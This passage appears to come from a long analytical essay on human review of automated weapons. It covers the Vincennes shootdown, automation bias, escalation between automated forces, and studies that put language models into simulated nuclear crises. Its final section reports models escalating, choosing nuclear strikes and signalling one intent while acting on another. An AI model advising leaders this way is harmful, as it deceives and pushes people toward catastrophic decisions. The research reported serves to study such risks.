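Giving operators more control would not have prevented the best-known air defence mistake of the 1980s. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that all 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings show a steady climb and no military transponder code. But the crew told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

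The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs how the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used. It probably picked up a reply from a military plane on the ground, and the operator reported an F-14. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own display.

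The ship detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before the decision, while he was directing the gun battle, and he had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles. His large screens could not show its altitude in real time, so he relied on what his officers told him.

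Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was ignoring warnings and was low enough to attack even at 13,000 feet. Crowe's argument shows that the captain had other reasons for alarm, but not that he would have fired at an aircraft he knew to be climbing. The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. All three men were judging their own armed forces, and the inquiry had no access to evidence that Iran held.

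The officer who advised the captain of the Vincennes had most of what a reviewer needs: experience, the captain's trust, and the correct altitude on his console. He could have caught the mistake with a glance, but he already believed the aircraft was attacking. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to trust theirs more.

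### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley blames the Patriot shootdowns partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Accident investigations cover only the cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how common the tendency is, though experiments can in principle.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias with a military theme. The researchers recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. The researchers varied how much testing and training the adviser supposedly had, and looked at whether people changed their answers after receiving the advice.

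People who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, the participant's general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse reviewers by giving them enough knowledge to feel confident but not enough to notice the system's limits. The study is only weak evidence for this, because people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the military, since fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to think differently from the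 public. The argument is less convincing for a Patriot crew whom the Army had drilled to trust one particular machine and who believed a missile was about to hit them.

Horowitz and Kahn also cite research by Chong and colleagues, who found that people often blame themselves for mistakes and keep relying on an AI system that performs badly. Other studies they cite found that people who see a normally reliable system fail once may then distrust it too much. An operator can therefore trust a system too much or too little, depending heavily on what he has recently seen.

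None of these results shows how often targeting officers catch mistakes in a target list produced by software. The public evidence from 2026 on AI targeting advice comes mostly from investigations of real strikes, such as the one at Minab. Such an investigation can show that people relied too heavily on the advice in one case, but not how often this happens.

### Whether people do better

Soldiers also kill the wrong people when no software is involved. On 23 March 2003, the day the Patriot crew destroyed the Tornado, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. In the same war, an American pilot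 fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

Fear, fatigue and boredom don't affect software. If a simple program had read the airliner's altitude aloud, the captain of the Vincennes would have heard that the plane was climbing. Instead, the sailor who was supposed to tell him ended up shouting that it was descending. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, but a computer can do it indefinitely.

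People are also too slow in some situations. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a highly automated defence, and that operators who distrust it could let missiles through. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 the automatic Patriot system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

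A fair comparison of human and machine error requires both to do the same task under the same conditions. The old figures for recognising tanks, 84 per cent for soldiers and about 60 per cent for Maven, can still illustrate what happens when an army attacks only if both agree. If their mistakes were independent, far fewer wrong targets would pass both checks, but the soldier and the software would both recognise only about half of the real tanks. Staff planning air strikes can often accept missing targets because they can look again the next day, but a crew defending a city against missiles cannot accept this.

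In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos argues from his own mistake that people should keep making the lethal decisions in ground combat. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

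Ramos argues that software matches patterns, whereas a soldier can work out intentions. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he thinks more data will not teach a computer to tell which. But in his own case, a person with experience, good information and full authority still made the wrong decision, so the case alone is weak evidence that human judgement prevents such mistakes. It may instead show how agreement can mislead people. The snipers and gunners may have seen what the radio messages had led them to expect, much as several men on the Vincennes came to believe that the aircraft was descending.

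Having a person make the decision helped after the shot. Ramos heard a panicked radio call at once, which a drone that had lost its link could not have received, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but they have more to do with stopping a mistake and answering for it than with preventing it.

Both Patriot shootdowns happened in the air, where Ramos thinks telling objects apart is straightforward. This weakens his suggestion that autonomous weapons may work there. His most useful suggestion, a more modest one, is that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. The software would give the person a reason to doubt, and he would still decide.

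### Designs that improve review

The US Army has tried several changes to the Patriot since 2003, with mostly discouraging results. Putting launchers on standby failed within weeks because the step meant to give commanders a second look also released the weapon. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, so there were no more mistakes, but no more enemy missiles came either. Hawley points out that when a missile does come, there is often too little time to ask for permission.

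The most thorough trial involved new software and a larger command post for the whole battalion, because the Army no longer thought it workable for two people in a van to run an engagement. The post resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, the type of room where the crew of the Vincennes made their mistakes. Hawley watched the preparations, which lasted until the summer of 2006, and reported that attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had not reached the training standard, so the test could not show whether the design would work with better-trained crews.

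Training has improved somewhat. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other posts before mastering the job. Similar mistakes kept appearing in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know from experience when the system is likely to be wrong. That is sensible, but it takes years and is hard to reconcile with the hope that automation will save labour.

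Better displays are a cheaper remedy. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The captain could then have seen the most important fact without anyone having to report it. But Crowe based this recommendation on one accident, not on tests of such a display. Warnings about contradictory evidence, like those Palantir added to Maven after Minab, have a similar appeal, but Palantir has published no figures on how many mistakes they miss or how often they are false alarms. If most of the warnings were false, officers would soon learn to dismiss them.

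Other changes have to come before any operator sees the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the Pentagon should certify systems before it awards a contract. The Army's experience with the Patriot supports the first claim. Hawley found that the developers had assumed operators would make up for the system's known classification errors, and that nobody had tested whether they could. The British inquiry thought the criteria that matched the Tornado should have been much narrower. A crew with a minute to decide could not have changed those criteria, but the Army had nearly 20 years to do so between putting the Patriot into service and the invasion of Iraq.

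## How automated forces could escalate a conflict

Automated forces could make a conflict larger or more violent in four ways. First, a weapon could attack an opponent by accident, and the opponent might retaliate. When Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, nobody shot back, because the victims were on the same side. Second, weapons on both sides could respond to each other's attacks faster than leaders can stop them. Third, one side could signal that it wants to stop, and the other side's software could fail to recognise the signal. Fourth, leaders could take risks with drones that they would not take with crews.

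### Accidental attacks

Strategists distinguish accidental escalation, which starts with something nobody planned, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned action provokes an unexpected response. The Center for a New American Security's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) gives the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident as an example of accidental escalation. Bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. The attack appears to have been imaginary, but it helped bring the United States directly into the Vietnam War. The defence secretary apparently contributed too, by lying to Congress because he wanted deeper American involvement.

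CNAS accepts that few major wars have begun with an accident between ships or aircraft, but it sees a higher risk between the United States and China, partly because striking first with missiles gives a large advantage. A smaller fleet that fires the first surprise salvo can become the larger one within minutes. A captain who suffers an unexplained attack therefore has a reason to fire back immediately and with greater force.

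When an autonomous weapon attacks, the opponent may struggle to tell whether anyone ordered it to. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation*, an Australian defence paper, lists mistaking errors for deliberate acts among its main routes to escalation. A government whose drone malfunctioned could say so, but a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim. If ten drones with the same faulty software attack ten patrol boats at once, the victims will probably assume that somebody planned it.

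### A model of automatic retaliation

A simple model shows how an exchange could grow after the first shot. Suppose one side answers every attack with one *k*₁ times as large, and the other side answers with one *k*₂ times as large. After each side has responded once, the size of the attack has been multiplied by *k*₁ × *k*₂. The exchange grows if this product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

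With *k* = 1.2 on both sides, the product is 1.44. If one side fires a single shot, the 10th response is about 6 shots (1.2¹⁰) and the 30th is about 237 (1.2³⁰), by which time the two sides have fired about 1,400 shots in all. This can happen even if neither side wants to escalate, because *k* will be 1.2 for both if each intends to match the other's attacks but overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20 per cent.

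Faster responses let a conflict escalate further before anyone can intervene, even if the attacks grow by the same proportion each time. Suppose each attack is on average 20% larger than the one before, and leaders need 20 minutes to learn what is happening and stop their forces. At one response every two minutes, the latest attack would by then be about 6 times the size of the first. At one every 30 seconds, it would be about 1,470 times the size.

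Weapons also take time to arrive, so faster decisions may speed up an exchange only slightly. If each drone flies for ten minutes, cutting each decision from a minute to a second shortens 30 successive responses from five and a half hours to about five. The danger is greater at short range or with missiles that arrive in seconds.

Real forces have limits that the model lacks:

- **Finite stocks.** If each side in the example had 100 drones, the side that received the first shot would run short on the 19th response. That would end the drone exchange, but a government that had run out of drones might turn to other weapons.
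- **Rules of engagement.** These are a military's orders about when its forces may fire. A rule that allows a unit to attack only the launcher that fired at it would keep the response small however many weapons the unit had.
- **Pauses.** Crews reload, commanders wait for reports, and night or weather interrupts the fighting. During a pause, leaders can discover that the first shot was a mistake.

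The response factor is also unlikely to stay constant, and nobody has measured it for automated forces. It is close to zero for the oldest automatic weapons. A Goalkeeper gun destroys an incoming missile but does not attack the ship that launched it, so the other side has no new attack to respond to. The model becomes relevant when an army lets software attack the source of the fire.

There is no documented case of such an exchange between automated forces running out of control. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". The joke is somewhat dated, since drones in Ukraine now appear to choose some targets themselves. But no public evidence suggests that those drones respond automatically to enemy attacks.

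### The stock-market comparison

Writers who fear a runaway exchange of automated attacks often call it a "flash war", after the American stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both make the comparison. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the crash in *The Flash Crash* (2010), using trade records timed to the second.

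At 2.32 that afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders pushed the volume up, the program sold faster. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, took the last offers to buy before slower traders could reach them. The price of the contracts fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The study concluded that the fast traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it.

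The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given to Congress by the chairman of the exchange's parent company, explains that the pause starts automatically if a chain of pending orders would move the price by more than six index points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the computers don't match them. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover, and 23 minutes later it had risen 6.4 per cent.

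Duffy was defending his own exchange, but Kirilenko and colleagues, who did their research for the American futures regulator, also recommend short pauses. Individual shares, which provide a rough comparison, had no such mechanism, and some kept falling for minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, never took effect because the market had fallen by just under 10 per cent and the threshold at that time of day was 20 per cent.

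The comparison with war is useful in one respect, because separate programs, each following instructions its owner thought reasonable, together produced a result none of the owners wanted. A weapon programmed to match incoming fire "whatever the cause" would resemble the program that sold regardless of price.

But the 2010 crash stopped partly because traders shared an exchange that could halt all of them at once. Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out that battlefields lack such circuit breakers, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that without a way to halt every side, a human in the loop may only delay escalation. According to Duffy, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading during the crash, orders moved to venues with fewer buyers, and some shares fell further. Similarly, a side that pauses alone in a war may be attacked again.

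Low prices also attract buyers, which helps to slow a market crash. Damage in war has no comparable calming effect and may provoke anger. Nor can a missile strike be reversed the way an exchange cancels mistaken trades. But trading computers are built to respond to each other millions of times a day, whereas most weapons still require an order. The flash crash therefore shows that automated systems can interact badly, but it is little help in estimating how likely a flash war is.

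### Signals and wargames

Wargames offer more direct evidence, because the players have to make military decisions. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND reported on a game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, as a government might by moving a warship closer to a disputed coast.

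The signal may not work outside a game. According to CNAS, an opponent cannot readily verify whether a drone is acting autonomously or under remote control. A government could announce that it had switched its drones to automatic, but the opponent would have to take its word. The switch would also make an accident more likely, whether or not the opponent noticed the signal.

RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If another ship turns away and switches off its targeting radar, a captain may recognise that its crew wants to avoid a fight. A weapon that identifies targets only by shape and size would still classify the ship as a target. Designers could program the weapon to recognise some signals, but an enemy could then fake them to escape attack.

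People misread signals too, and can escalate a conflict without any machine error. In a 2014 simulation for the US Department of Defense, the Chinese side avoided striking American forces, not realising that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States in. The American side then struck mainland China, which crossed China's red line. RAND's game supports the claim that speed can add to this danger, but one exploratory game cannot show how much more often automated forces would escalate than ordinary ones.

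Some newer experiments replace the human players with AI models. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) does this for a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. These experiments test the models' judgement rather than how commanders use autonomous weapons.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The best evidence that unmanned forces might calm a crisis comes from the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he gave national security professionals crisis scenarios in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and he checked the results with a survey experiment. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave about his research, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

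A real case is consistent with the controlled games. On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. No wider war followed, which The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) attributes to the absence of a crew. That is plausible, but the games are better evidence about the cause because nobody can rerun the crisis with a pilot in the aircraft.

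More frequent incidents may offset this restraint. Lin-Greenberg also argues that states use force more often when they can send drones, because leaders risk less. Opponents may also feel freer to shoot at drones, which fits RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better. The overall risk of war depends on how often incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. In a hypothetical example, if drones made incidents five times as common but each was a tenth as likely to start a war, the risk would halve. If incidents became ten times as common and each was a quarter as likely to do so, the risk would be two and a half times as high. The research does not provide reliable values for either number.

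The findings also cover only how people react to losing a drone, so they don't show that drones limit escalation in general. A state whose soldiers die in a drone strike has lost people, even if the attacker risked none. The officers who showed restraint had time to consider what they had lost. In the model's terms, their response factor for a lost drone was zero. A force programmed to return fire automatically would respond before anyone could choose restraint, so it could lose the main advantage of having no crew.

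### Possible brakes

The most direct way to prevent escalation is to limit automatic return fire. An army could let its weapons intercept incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on the launcher. An opponent cannot easily check such a rule, since it exists only in software and orders. But under the model, one side may benefit from adopting it alone. If one side's factor is 1.5 and the other limits its own to 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. The drawback is that a deliberate attacker would face a weaker immediate reply. CNAS expects governments to abandon limits on lethal autonomy under the pressure of a large war, so this limit is more promising in a crisis than after full-scale fighting has begun.

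Commanders can recall a weapon after launch only if their link to it works, and militaries want autonomy largely because links fail. Recall is even harder under water. The Atlantic Council, which ran a wargame about a conflict over Taiwan, notes that long-range underwater drones communicate too poorly for commanders to give them new tasks immediately. A weapon could instead be programmed to stop searching for targets after a set time or when it loses contact. Either rule would limit how long a mistake could continue, but if the weapon stops when it loses contact, the enemy could easily end the attack by jamming the link.

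Leaders can use hotlines to explain an accident, but only if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union kept military links that helped to defuse crises. In March 2024, CNAS wrote that the United States and China had not been using similar links, despite some recent progress. China seemed to treat contact as a reward for good American behaviour, which would make the line least available in a crisis. A call also takes minutes, so it can stop a slow exchange but not one that doubles every few seconds.

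Governments can reduce incidents by agreeing how unmanned vehicles should behave. CNAS recommends shared radio frequencies, a ban on blinding the sensors that drones use to avoid collisions, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. It also suggests a signal to show when an operator has lost control. These measures are easier to check than programmed firing rules because other ships and aircraft can observe much of how the vehicles behave. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such safety rules even if China refused or cheated.

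The record of earlier agreements is mixed but encouraging. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number and severity of collisions at sea, although Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. No agreement can stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and CNAS doubts that an agreement would have prevented this. Agreements may still limit the damage. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their soldiers clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. Some soldiers died, but probably fewer than if they had used guns.

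## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

A leader who makes the final decision in a crisis still depends on staff to describe the situation and list the options, and language models have begun to do some of that work. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) give the example of an officer at US European Command who could give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack. If the commander has ten minutes to decide and one of the model's three options is a nuclear threat, the list could strongly affect the decision.

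Researchers have put language models into simulated nuclear crises to see what they choose. These studies are relevant to the use of models as advisers, but none shows that a state has given a model authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Those pledges do not cover advice from models.

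### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. According to Elbaum and Panter, who later reused the design, each country's model chose every day from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

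All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. A version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones, escalated most. That training may reduce escalation, but one model without it is weak evidence.

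Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, Lamparth's team found that the models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and that the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed. None of the nuclear studies below includes a similar comparison.

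### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

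In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then signaled what it intended to do and separately chose its actual move. Because the two could differ, Payne could measure bluffing. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other's move until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the options but not the values Payne gave them for scoring. Returning all forces to their starting positions was worth 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

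Payne also added accidents. Any choice at the nuclear level, even a warning, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. If the chance is 10 per cent, a side that makes ten such choices has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. In the simulations, 86 per cent of the games had at least one.

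### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

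Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but this probably overstates how often a model fired a weapon. His category covers every option valued at 450 or more, including a threat against cities and a final warning. A model that went straight to the threat without firing a weapon would therefore count as having used one. Even so, the models treated limited nuclear strikes as an ordinary option, whereas no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

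All-out war was much rarer. The 7 per cent for Gemini is one game of 14, and the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 is two. Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the side striking first would "likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both to all-out war.

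Claude never reached the top level, all-out war, but this was partly luck. It usually went no higher than threatening cities, two steps below, so a large enough accident would have taken it to the top level too. A model that reliably stops just short of catastrophe is still dangerous if the people and machines that carry out its choices make mistakes.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median highest level was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with deadlines.

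In one game, two states competed for mineral deposits that would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won.

Deadlines hardly changed the other two models' choices. With a deadline, the average value of GPT-5.2's choices rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The result is a warning about GPT-5.2 and a reason to test other models under time pressure, but it does not show that language models in general respond to deadlines this way.

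Payne also acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and the rise of a rival power. The games with deadlines included one about an imminent nuclear attack and one about the overthrow of the government, whose instructions included the words "all options must be considered". The contest over minerals is better evidence because its stakes were economic, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline applied, but his list of open-ended games does not include that scenario.

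A deadline in a game also differs from one in a real crisis because the game ends there. The opponent cannot retaliate after the last turn and nobody has to live with the damage, so a strike that wins the territory carries no penalty under the rules. When a president has ten minutes before missiles land, the war continues after the deadline.

### Threats, lies and concessions

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions valued at 450 or more, Payne gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. These figures describe how three models responded to each other, not whether threats deter human leaders, which is the subject of Thomas Schelling's theory of commitment.

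The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Payne's most dramatic example of deception is less convincing. He says GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploited it with a devastating surprise. But on that turn GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

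No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, about 7 per cent of all choices. When they de-escalated, they used less violence but gave nothing up. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to capitulate.

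The game's rules are a simpler explanation for at least part of it. A player who chose a low value lost territory and moved closer to defeat, and the scoring did not reward a settlement. A real government, by contrast, may avoid a war by giving up a border post. To find out whether models refuse to compromise in general, researchers would need a game in which both sides can gain from compromise.

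### Asking the same question five times

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight American and Chinese models for single recommendations instead of letting them fight each other. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis or conflict and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every version five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

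In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, and every other model did so in less than 2 per cent of answers, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice.

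For a military staff, the inconsistency of the answers is more worrying. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that another run might reverse it. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25 per cent of prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, with 72 per cent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

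How often models chose a nuclear option also depended on the country they advised, averaging 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The ranking of countries evidently depends on what the researchers ask, since in an earlier benchmark led by Jensen, which covered foreign policy more broadly, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter.

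Extra pressure had a smaller effect. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The multiple-choice format may also have hidden more cautious advice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all the subjects tested, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included anything nuclear.

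### Changing only the language

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a model's decision depends on the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models to win and did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt. He varied whether the country was losing, level or far ahead, wrote each version in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination 30 times.

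When the country was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, the rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When the country was losing, the rate barely changed, from 97 to 90 per cent. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate when the country was far ahead also fell, from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

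By the rule of three, no launches in only 30 runs is still compatible with a true launch rate as high as about 10 per cent. But a fall from 93 to 17 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the prompt. Japanese answers often mentioned moral duty or millions of deaths, and Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, influenced the model. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the answers almost never mentioned either city.

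In the same experiment, an instruction to reason in English, which Claude Sonnet was presumably doing anyway, raised its launch rate in English runs of this scenario to 93 per cent, from 40 per cent in the main test. The instruction had no strategic content, yet it changed the rate almost as much as the switch to Japanese. Other languages do not always make models safer. In one scenario, Gemini Pro launched in 53 per cent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

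### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should be able to restrain it. Elbaum and Panter tested this in the neutral version of the 14-day game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each condition ten times. The game scored each action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

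| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting worked best. It eliminated nuclear attacks, though there had been only about six across all ten runs to begin with. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

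Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that part of the escalation in the early studies came from careless use, but they tested only one small model in one scenario. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's game, so a lower temperature would hardly have helped. The escalation score also doesn't measure whether the advice protected the country's interests, so a country that gave in to every demand would look like a success.

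### Which findings recur

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
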